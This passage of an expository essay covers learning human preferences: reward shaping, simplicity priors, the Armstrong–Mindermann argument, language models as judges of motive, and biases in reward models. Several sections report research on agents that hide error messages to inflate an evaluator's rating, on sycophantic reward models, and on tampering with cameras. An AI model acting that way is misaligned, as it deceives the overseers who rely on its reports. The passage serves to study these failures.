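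Reward shaping explains the result for discounting. Adding a shaping term $\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward does not change the predictions of a model with discount factor $\gamma_1$. But if the person's discount factor is $\gamma_2$, the terms no longer cancel, and an extra reward of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(s')$ remains. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential $\Phi$ of 1,000 in one state, the extra reward is 10 points for every visit to that state. Any difference between the two factors, however small, can produce an arbitrarily large extra reward if the potential is large enough.

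Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Suppose a person prefers one of two options by 0.001 points. With $\beta=2$ they choose it 50.05 per cent of the time, and with the opposite preference they would choose it 49.95 per cent of the time, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the observed frequency is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for any feedback model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function.

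These are worst-case results, and a simplicity prior can rule out some of the worst cases. A prior that favours small numbers gives low probability to a potential of 1,000 at one arbitrary spot. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function is probably sparse, and the algorithm returns a sparse one whenever one fits, then the feedback model only has to be robust among sparse reward functions. For example, if only a single transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so getting it wrong does no harm. This helps only if the true reward function is sparse, which the person's behaviour may not reveal.

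### Evaluators who see only part of the result

The hidden laptop has a close counterpart in the training of language models. A software agent may run dozens of commands while its evaluator reads a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when evaluators compare outcomes they only partly see. They assume that an evaluator who observes $o$ forms a belief $B(\xi\mid o)$ about what really happened and makes a noisily rational choice based on the average return,

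$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_{\xi}B(\xi\mid o)\,G(\xi).$$

Standard training treats this average as if it were the true return.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics software and can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it hides a failure, and otherwise that the agent didn't try, gives it a value of $0.1\times(-6)=-0.6$. Hiding the failure therefore scores −0.6 while showing it scores −5, although the hidden failure is the worse outcome.

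Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate the result by more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the agent gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating the result. Lang and colleagues prove that if each outcome always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

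In a second example, both failures arise in one task, installing the Python package NumPy, where the default log is empty if the installation succeeds. When the simulated evaluator took an empty log as a sign of success, the agent skipped the installation. When the evaluator doubted that an empty log meant success, the agent installed the package but printed a long log that the evaluator did not want to read. Giving the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs fixed both cases.

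Across four such tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correct beliefs found it in three, once by luck. In the remaining test, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same with or without the hiding instruction, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two rewards. As in the hidden laptop example, the reward function remains ambiguous even with a correct feedback model and unlimited data.

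Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's beliefs leave no such ambiguity, a small error in modelling those beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than the results on discounting, but the size of the resulting error depends on how clearly the observations separate different outcomes. Someone also has to find out what evaluators believe, whereas those beliefs were supplied in the experiments. For evidence beyond toy examples, Lang and colleagues point to experiments from 2024 in which language models learned deceptive behaviour from the feedback of evaluators who had limited time or saw only part of the work.

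A machine that can influence people may also change the feedback they give. The essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because almost all the difficulty lies in the rule for updating it. In its example, a machine assumes that people know what they want and choose accordingly, with some noise. If the machine gives someone heroin and the person asks for more, it treats the request as evidence that the person values heroin.

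A commenter replies that deliberately rigging the evidence requires both a fixed learning rule and a separate planner with information the rule lacks. A single system that is uncertain about one fixed reward function has no reason to rig its evidence. The reply seems right about the incentive, but it does not correct the mistaken rule. The commenter accepts that such a system could still offer heroin as a test, with no intent to rig the evidence, and draw the wrong conclusion.

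### Signs of a consistent error

Random errors follow a predictable pattern, so a departure from it is a reason to investigate before accepting the simplest reward function that fits. If the person minds both hazards equally, their choices between the laptop route and the carpet route should split about evenly, and the chance of five answers in a row for the laptop route is only 3 per cent. Such a run could mean that the person does not mind the laptop, or that something is wrong with the answers.

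Another sign is that different kinds of feedback support different reward functions. When shown routes on a screen, the person behind the chair might approve every route over the laptop, yet steer around it when carrying the coffee in person. Fitting a reward function to each kind of feedback separately reveals the conflict, while pooling all the feedback may hide it by lowering the estimated $\beta$. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, which is a similar conflict between words and actions.

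The inferred reward may also change with something that should not affect it. If early and late answers give different results, the person may have been learning. Alice's change of course near the donut shop suggests that her choices depend on how soon she could have a donut. Low reliability estimates concentrated on one person, place or type of question are more worrying than the same number scattered at random, because independent mistakes would not tend to cluster.

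When evaluators see only part of the result, the most direct check is to inspect a sample of outcomes in full and compare them with the original ratings. If the ratings are too high mainly where the log is short or empty, the agent is probably benefiting from what the evaluators cannot see.

All of these checks need feedback gathered under different conditions. If the person always answers from behind the chair, they will choose the laptop route over the carpet route about 88 per cent of the time, which is exactly what the carpet-only reward predicts. The data will show no sign of the error until the person moves or the robot asks someone else.

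## Whether simplicity can separate what people want from how they err

Every method so far has assumed something about how people choose. A machine could instead try to learn people's wishes and errors together, by searching for the simplest account of their behaviour that covers both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this search will fail. They prove part of their argument and only make a case for the rest, which is the subject of most of the dispute.

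### Splitting a known policy

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the planner as a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A person with reward function $R$ follows the policy

$$\pi=p(R).$$

The planner $p$ contains all of the person's biases. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy $\pi$, or what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer would teach the observer nothing. The remaining task is to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function $R$. They call a pair $(p,R)$ compatible if it produces $\pi$.

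Their first theorem states that every reward function $R$ is compatible with every policy $\pi$. To prove it, they pair $R$ with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A person who always steers around the laptop may therefore want coffee spilled on it, but have a planner that steers around it regardless. More varied evidence helped with reward shaping, but it does not help here, because a planner can respond in any way to each new room.

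Armstrong gives an example in which the observer knows an agent's entire program, but the program is consistent with three accounts of what the agent wants. The agent starts by pressing the left button every turn, and switches between the left and right buttons each time an outsider presses a third button. It may want to press the left button, in which case the third button acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the right button, in which case the third button frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or the third button may change which of the other two gives it pleasure.

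### Three useless explanations

It is no surprise that one can infer nothing without assumptions. The usual remedy is a simplicity prior, and here it has to cover the planner as well as the reward function:

$$P(p,R)\;\propto\;2^{-K(p,R)},$$

where $K(p,R)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs both. One might expect this to penalise a strange planner heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three useless pairs, which they call degenerate, escape with almost no penalty.

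| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do anything else, and errs at every step |

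To see why these pairs are short, take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is, and let $K_{\min}$ be its length. Now write a program that first produces this pair, then applies its planner to its reward function to get $\pi$, and finally places $\pi$ inside the planner that ignores rewards. The last two steps need the same few lines of code for every person. If those lines take $c$ bits, the first degenerate pair has a length of at most

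$$K_{\min}+c.$$

The same reasoning works for the other two. In most programming languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes one short loop.

The result depends on the language, because description lengths always do. A language could use the single character "0" for the correct planner and reward function and give every other pair an extremely long description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs take few bits.

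### Reversing the reward

For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward function then leaves the behaviour unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

In the coffee example, the natural explanation is that the person takes the route with the highest reward, and that passing over the laptop subtracts 1. The reversed explanation is that the person takes the route with the lowest reward, and that passing over the laptop adds 1. Both predict that the person will steer around the laptop wherever it is. Their descriptions are also about equally long, since one says "highest" and "subtracts" where the other says "lowest" and "adds". But a robot that maximises the reversed reward function will carry coffee over the laptop whenever it can.

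Noisily rational choice has the same symmetry. Its formula depends only on the product $\beta R$, and $\beta R=(-\beta)(-R)$. A person with $\beta=2$ who dislikes passing over the laptop and a person with $\beta=-2$ who likes it just as much therefore have the same probability of giving each answer. The earlier calculations ruled out the second person only by assuming that $\beta$ was positive, an assumption that no answer about routes could have supported.

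Opposite reward functions can fit the same behavior even if neither requires a person who reliably picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. If she judges his hand by the odds, she expects to win, so she probably wants the money. If she judges it by his confidence, she expects to lose, so she may be trying to flatter him by letting him win. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice acts sensibly under both.

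### What the theorems leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within a constant of the length of the shortest compatible pair, and a reversed pair is within a constant of the length of the original. They conjecture informally, but do not prove, that the intended pair, the one that matches human judgements about the person's wishes and mistakes, is longer than the degenerate ones.

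The gap matters because a small difference in length makes a large difference in probability. If $c$ is 20 bits, the theorems allow the intended pair to be 20 bits shorter than a degenerate pair or 20 bits longer, so the prior could favour either one by about a million to one.

Later work often cites the paper without this distinction. For example, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) cites it for the claim that people's preferences cannot be inferred from their behaviour alone. The first theorem supports that claim if "alone" means without any assumptions, but it does not show that adding a simplicity prior would fail.

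The main argument for the conjecture concerns information. As *Preferences and biases, the information argument* puts it, human preferences and biases together contain more information than human behaviour does. Given the intended pair, one can compute how much the person loses through their mistakes, starting from any state $s$:

$$b(s)=V^*_R(s)-V^\pi_R(s).$$

The first term is the reward that the best policy would collect from $s$ on average, and the second is what the person's own policy collects. For a real person, $b$ would be complicated. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias, called anchoring, would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each individual. By contrast, $b$ is zero for the first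 two degenerate pairs, and for the third the person loses exactly one point at every step.

A program for the intended pair therefore contains enough information to produce both $\pi$ and $b$. If $q$ is the shortest program for $\pi$, then up to a constant

$$K(p,R)\;\ge\;K(\pi)+K(b\mid q),$$

where $K(b\mid q)$ is the number of extra bits needed to produce $b$ from $q$. The degenerate pairs are only a constant longer than $K(\pi)$. If $b$ needs 1,000 extra bits, the intended pair starts out behind by a factor of about $2^{1000}$. If $b$ follows easily from $q$, the argument fails.

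Armstrong and Mindermann argue that $b$ does not follow easily, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. An account of someone's biases would thus reflect the culture and history of whoever wrote it, and the behaviour being explained does not determine those.

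This shows that some extra information is needed, but not how much. Picking one of 1,000 schools of opinion takes only 10 bits. Most of the extra length would have to come from what the schools agree on, and their disagreements don't show how long that part is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have tried and failed to find a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour, though both authors accept that this is not a proof.

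A reviewer of an earlier draft for NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, identified the same weakness. The draft assumed that the biases were complex even for someone who knew the policy, which the reviewer called a strong assumption without a justification. The reviewer also noted that the constants could be large, which would make the results much less impressive. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation persuaded the reviewer to raise the score, but the final paper still presents the assumption as a conjecture.

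### If the intended pair is the shortest

Everything proved so far would remain true if the intended pair were the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. Each degenerate pair contains $\pi$, and the shortest way to write $\pi$ would then be to apply the intended planner to the intended reward function. The degenerate pairs would therefore be the intended pair plus some extra code, and a search that started with the shortest programs would find the intended pair first.

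None of the arguments for the conjecture rules this out. Human biases are complex, which makes the intended pair long, but any program that reproduces the behaviour must also reproduce its biased parts. The intended pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every other pair, since each adds a claim about what the person wants. The information argument is stronger than that general point because it refers to a specific complicated object, $b$. But if $q$ consists of the intended planner and reward function, $b$ takes only a few more bits to compute.

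The argument may also prove too much, because it applies to physics as well. The laws of nature $L$ act on initial conditions $C$ to produce the history of the universe, $E=L(C)$. One degenerate theory has empty initial conditions and a law stating that $E$ happens. Another puts all of $E$ into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. By the same reasoning, both are at most slightly longer than the shortest theory. Physicists have not found a complete theory either, yet few people would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

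People also seem to use simplicity when they judge each other. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and only when others are watching. One explanation is that he does care but has a separate excuse for each time he didn't give. A shorter one is that he wants to be seen to care. Many people would accept the second explanation because it needs no excuses.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

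Physicists who could predict every event, including the result of every experiment anyone might run, would have solved most of their problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer starts with the equivalent knowledge about a person and still does not know what the person wants. The two problems are more alike when the question is what would have happened otherwise. If the only law is that $E$ happens, then posting nuclear launch codes online would have changed nothing. To answer such questions sensibly, physicists need the correct division between laws and initial conditions, just as a robot needs the correct division between planner and reward.

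But physicists have evidence about that division, because the same laws act on many different starting conditions and experimenters can set up new ones. An observer of one person sees the planner's output for only one reward function. Researchers could try to get more evidence by giving people a known goal, such as winning a game for money, and studying their mistakes. They would then have to assume that people adopt the goal and that they make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

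The reversed pair differs even more. Defenders of simplicity reply that one can also add two cancelling minus signs to a theory in physics, and that a search for short programs would not choose the longer version. This reply works only if the minus signs add length, and in the coffee example they add almost none. Physicists can choose which electric charge to call "positive" by convention, because swapping the labels changes no prediction. But the sign of a robot's reward determines whether it protects the laptop or flies over it.

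The objection succeeds against the conjecture, which remains open because nobody has compared the lengths of the competing explanations. But the objection gives little reason to rely on simplicity in practice. The intended pair would be the shortest explanation only if the shortest description of a human being consisted of one reward function and one process for pursuing it. A short description of a brain might instead list habits, drives and reactions to other people, and someone would still have to decide which of these are wishes to respect and which are errors to correct.

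Predicting what people will do does not require separating their goals from their mistakes, so a simplicity prior can work well for prediction even if it fails to identify those goals. Rawat and Rust describe the same division in economics. Reduced-form models can predict some effects of a policy without assuming that people are rational, but they cannot show whether it would leave people better off, because that requires knowing their preferences. A robot may need only predictions to keep out of someone's way, but to improve on that person's choices it must identify which ones were mistakes.

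### Counting running time

The shortest program for someone's behaviour might be absurdly slow, whereas a brain has to act within seconds. This suggests replacing pure description length with a speed prior, which also penalises long computations. One measure of this kind is

$$Kt(p,R)=\min_{\alpha_p,\,\alpha_R}\Big[\ell(\alpha_p)+\ell(\alpha_R)+\log_2 t\Big],$$

where $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ are programs for the planner and the reward function, $\ell$ is a program's length, and $t$ is the time they take to produce the behaviour together. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit.

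Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs remain simple when the complexity measure adds the logarithm of the running time $t$. A planner that does not use the reward takes about as long to run as $\pi$. The greedy planner is slower because it runs $\pi$ again to check the reward of each action. With four possible moves, it takes about four times as long, which adds only 2 bits. The extra time could matter under a measure that adds $t$ instead of its logarithm. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra time by letting the planner read the reward function's code, detect that it contains $\pi$, and run $\pi$ once.

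Like the earlier results, these show that the degenerate pairs are nearly the best, but they don't settle whether the intended pair is better. A speed prior could favour the intended pair if goals are a fast way to generate human behaviour, but nobody has shown that they are.

Penalising complexity in only one half of the pair makes things worse. A penalty on the reward function alone selects the zero function, together with a planner that produces all the behaviour by itself, while a penalty on the planner alone selects the greedy planner. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would still allow a planner that ignores rewards in half of all situations and is greedy in the rest.

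In the proofs, simplicity means short program length, whereas most practical methods penalize large weights or many features. In a note on Armstrong's version of the argument, Rohin Shah calls it suggestive for such penalties, since the proof does not clearly extend to them. The methods in the earlier sections mostly avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance and applying the simplicity prior only to the reward function.

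### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Simplicity priors lack what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a goal or a mistake, which cannot be learned by observing behaviour. One example is the assumption that $\beta$ is positive, which takes one bit to specify and excludes the reversed explanation of the coffee choices. Two or three such assumptions would exclude all the degenerate pairs in the table, but slightly altered versions would take their place, like the planner that is greedy only half the time. Excluding those too requires more detailed assumptions about which mistakes people make.

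A designer can do this by listing possible mistakes and estimating how strong each one is, as in the earlier model of Alice and the donut shop. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies this method to language models. Its reward function weighs the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Its planner can discount later results, look only one step ahead on some turns, repeat its previous action, or choose without regard to value. The model includes these mistakes because a player who takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish or may only be failing to plan ahead.

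Abels and colleagues used language models as players, so they could tell each player what to value, using 24 sets of priorities, and then compare these instructions with the inferred preferences. Across three games about shared resources and common costs, estimating preferences and mistakes together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning. A model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. Preferences estimated from standard economic questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently help.

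The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, but differed from them in ways that depended on the game and the language model. The estimates may be wrong, or the language model may not have adopted the priorities it was given. The choices alone are not enough to tell which, so even an experiment with instructed goals depends on an assumption about whether the model adopted them.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, both of which make her call. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the programs can tell that only the first Alice wants money. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nothing in a human brain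 is labelled that way. Armstrong's agent with the three buttons also shows that even a complete program may not determine what an agent wants.

### Judgements that people share

People guess each other's goals all the time, and the person whose goal was guessed often confirms it. It would be absurd to think that the chess champion Garry Kasparov, playing the computer Deep Blue for \$700,000, was trying to lose and won by accident. But if he made a weak move in that match and the same move against his young daughter, he may well have been trying to let his daughter win. An observer can tell these identical moves apart by knowing what prize money and children mean to people.

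According to Armstrong and Mindermann, shared normative assumptions let people infer what others want from their behaviour, even though the theorems seem to rule this out. Human minds are built alike, so different people interpret the same behaviour in roughly the same way. This explanation suggests copying the shared assumptions into a machine.

Labelled examples are one way to separate what people want from how they err. A machine could first learn to predict behaviour without any notion of goals, and then receive many cases that people have marked as "this is what she wanted" or "this was a mistake". It would learn a loose category from these cases, as a new factory worker learns what a colleague means by a machine "playing up" without hearing a definition. This is consistent with the theorems, because the labels contain the normative assumptions.

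Developers already do something similar when they train a program to detect clickbait. They collect articles that people are likely to click on but would not want to read. They can observe the clicks, but they have to judge for themselves what people would not want to read. Such judgements are fairly safe when people agree and the cases are familiar. They offer much less guidance about situations that no labeller has seen, such as when a machine has altered people's desires, and mistakes in those situations could be very harmful.

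### Language models as judges of motive

These judgements may be easier to get from language models, since their training text contains many explanations, excuses and criticisms of people's behaviour. *Preferences and biases* suggests that if a machine understands human concepts, giving it a collection of psychology research and telling it to treat the findings as roughly true might be enough. In an informal test, the early language model GPT-3 gave sensible answers to both chess questions. Its answers were that Kasparov definitely wanted to beat Deep Blue, and that when playing his daughter he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

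Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) provide a more systematic test in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They first asked models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Stronger models' predictions were generally closer to the rule, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.94 for GPT-4o, so greater ability did not remove the error.

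In the second test, the models had to infer preferences from 47 decisions in which someone chose one group of sweets over others. They judged how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the decisions correlated with people's ranking at 0.97, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

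Liu and colleagues explain both results by pointing out that people also overestimate how rational others are, so a model that shares this assumption will agree with people about motives while mispredicting what they do. Language models are therefore promising as a record of how people interpret each other, but less reliable for finding mistakes, because a model that assumes choices are rational will tend to treat errors as preferences.

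The gambling test, however, also relies on a normative assumption. Someone who takes a guaranteed \$50 over an even chance of \$110 gives up \$5 on average. This may be a mistake, or the person may dislike risk. Liu and colleagues use average payoff as their standard of rationality, so they count every such choice as irrational. The test shows that the models predicted people's choices poorly, but not which of those choices were errors.

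*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had language models play the part of human participants in experiments on business decisions. The models' decisions were closer to optimal than people's on average, but this did not hold in every condition. In a forecasting task, every model reacted less to new sales figures than people did. This brought the models closer to the ideal when demand was stable, where people overreacted. When demand was unstable, people already reacted slightly too little, so the models were further from the ideal.

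Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found a problem for the idea of giving a model psychology research. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this isn't evidence that people like Tenits more. The models still favoured Tenits in their own later choices.

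Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The papers described it as a bias, but the models showed it in their own choices, and more strongly when the paper reported a stronger effect. Describing a behaviour as a mistake therefore does not ensure that a model will avoid it. However, the experiments did not test how the models judged people's choices, and a model could copy a bias while still labelling it correctly.

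A model's own goals are also a poor substitute for a person's. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. Asking a model what a particular person wants is therefore safer than having it choose for them.

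If a language model and a human judge agree about someone's motives, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The model learned from human writing and shares the human tendency to see others as rational, so the two judgments are not independent. A better check is to ask the person concerned, or to point out the supposed mistake and see whether they make the same choice again. Both checks still assume that people's considered answers reveal their wishes better than their first choices do.

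## Simple functions that fit the feedback for the wrong reason

Most of the methods so far state their simplicity prior as a formula, but the neural reward models that developers use to train language models don't. Developers choose a network, fit it to people's comparisons and use the resulting function. Many functions would fit the comparisons equally well, but the network's design makes some of them far more likely than others before training starts.

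### A prior nobody wrote down

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this hidden prior in small networks that read seven bits and output one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes everything such a network does, and there are $2^{128}$ possible strings, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity $K(f)$ with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that contain many repeated patterns. The probability of a function turned out to have an upper limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

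$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This is close to the description-length prior, although nobody put it there on purpose.

The strength of the bias matters because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a prior that shrinks as $2^{-K}$ cancels the growth and leaves every level of complexity about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the networks' initial weights from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function, but the networks nearly always computed complex ones.

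They then trained both kinds of network on half of the inputs and tested them on the other half. More than $10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The strongly biased networks also tended to learn a function simpler than the true one, which is worrying if the true function is what people want.

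Tests on handwritten digits and small photographs showed the same pattern, though the researchers could not calculate all the probabilities at that size. They expect other biases, which come from the training process, to also matter a lot in large models such as GPT-4. A reward model for language usually starts from a network that has already learned to predict text, so it most easily learns functions built from features the network already represents, such as an answer's length, tone and style.

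### When length predicts approval

Suppose people compare pairs of answers, and the better answer is usually also the longer one. A reward model could learn to judge quality or to count words. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this kind of choice as a problem of data compression. The best function is the one with the lowest total

$$L(R)+L(D\mid R),$$

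where $L(R)$ is the function's description length, as before, and $L(D\mid R)$ is the number of bits needed to record people's answers given the function's predictions.

Suppose counting words takes 20 bits to describe and predicts 80 per cent of the comparisons, while judging quality takes 1,000 bits and predicts 90 per cent. Recording each comparison then takes 0.72 bits with the word count and 0.47 bits with the quality judgement. The quality judgement gives a shorter total description only after about 3,900 comparisons, or about 32,000 if counting words predicted 89 per cent. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a partly synthetic benchmark and found that neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

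More data helps here only because quality predicts the ratings better than length does. If the raters like long answers, more ratings will strengthen the reward model's preference for length.

In image recognition, the preference for shortcuts depends partly on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, so that either half was enough to predict the label. A standard network relied mostly on the digit, the simpler half. Changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, could make a network rely more on either half. With enough training, though, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple features.

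Researchers had already found the same problem in learning from comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that irrelevant features, noisy answers and a partial view of the situation can each make it worse. A policy trained on the wrong reward function moved into situations unlike the training data, where predicted reward was high but true reward was low.

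### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking. To isolate the effect of length, they measured how often each model scored a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one, then repeated the comparison with a wordier version of the same correct answer. The original answers averaged under 190 words and the wordier ones 477. The added length changed the results for all five models, although it should have made no difference.

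The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Expressions of doubt also lowered the scores. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

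To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions for which a model scored the correct answer highest, then added the user's opinion to each question. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Ignorance doesn't easily explain these errors, since the models had got the same questions right without the opinion.

The models' rewards also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models' styles.

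### Removing one cue at a time

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases from finished reward models. A network represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged these lists over wordy answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $p$ that stands for wordiness. The correction removes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction:

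$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p.$$

The reward model then scores $h'$ instead of $h$. This worked well for length. On a general benchmark, the correlation between length and reward in the oldest model fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models.

The correction did not work for flattery, because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or doing some other harm. The network's representations of agreeing with the user and being correct overlap too much for one direction to separate them.

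Even a successful correction for one bias can shift the problem to another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward that subtracted points for length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
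| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, and reward models already score confident answers highly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

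Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the score uses the true reward function. This is because training produces new answers, which the fixed set does not determine. Researchers can detect the difference by comparing the answers of models trained with and without the correction, provided they also measure the other features that might have changed, but they will miss changes in any feature they don't measure. In a survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported all of this evidence.

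Another remedy is to build the reward model from parts that people can read. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a weight to each behaviour on a written rubric. The training comparisons came from the language model Gemma, which followed a constitution (a document of principles) that explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Penalising sycophancy more heavily substantially reduced how much ratings of the same content depended on whether users said they liked or disliked it.

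Designers can also require every weight to have the right sign, so that no undesirable behaviour earns a reward. This requirement is a normative assumption, much like the earlier one that $\beta$ is positive, and it protects only against undesirable behaviours that the rubric lists.

A more general defence is to distrust very simple functions that seem to solve hard problems. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so such a function probably relies on a shortcut. It proposes training a deliberately weak network first. If that network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut. This reverses the usual simplicity prior for the simplest functions, but someone still has to judge how complex the true function should be.

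### Copying the evaluator

Length, confidence and flattery earn high ratings because of how evaluators react to them. A function that returns whatever the evaluator would say accounts for all three, and it fits the feedback perfectly, including every mistake. For the coffee robot whose teacher sits behind a chair, this function would score each route by what the teacher would think of it from there.

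Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, has argued that a capable system may learn this function because it is simple. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions whose results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The system's internal model would then include the fact that the picture is false, and the problem is to get the system to report it.

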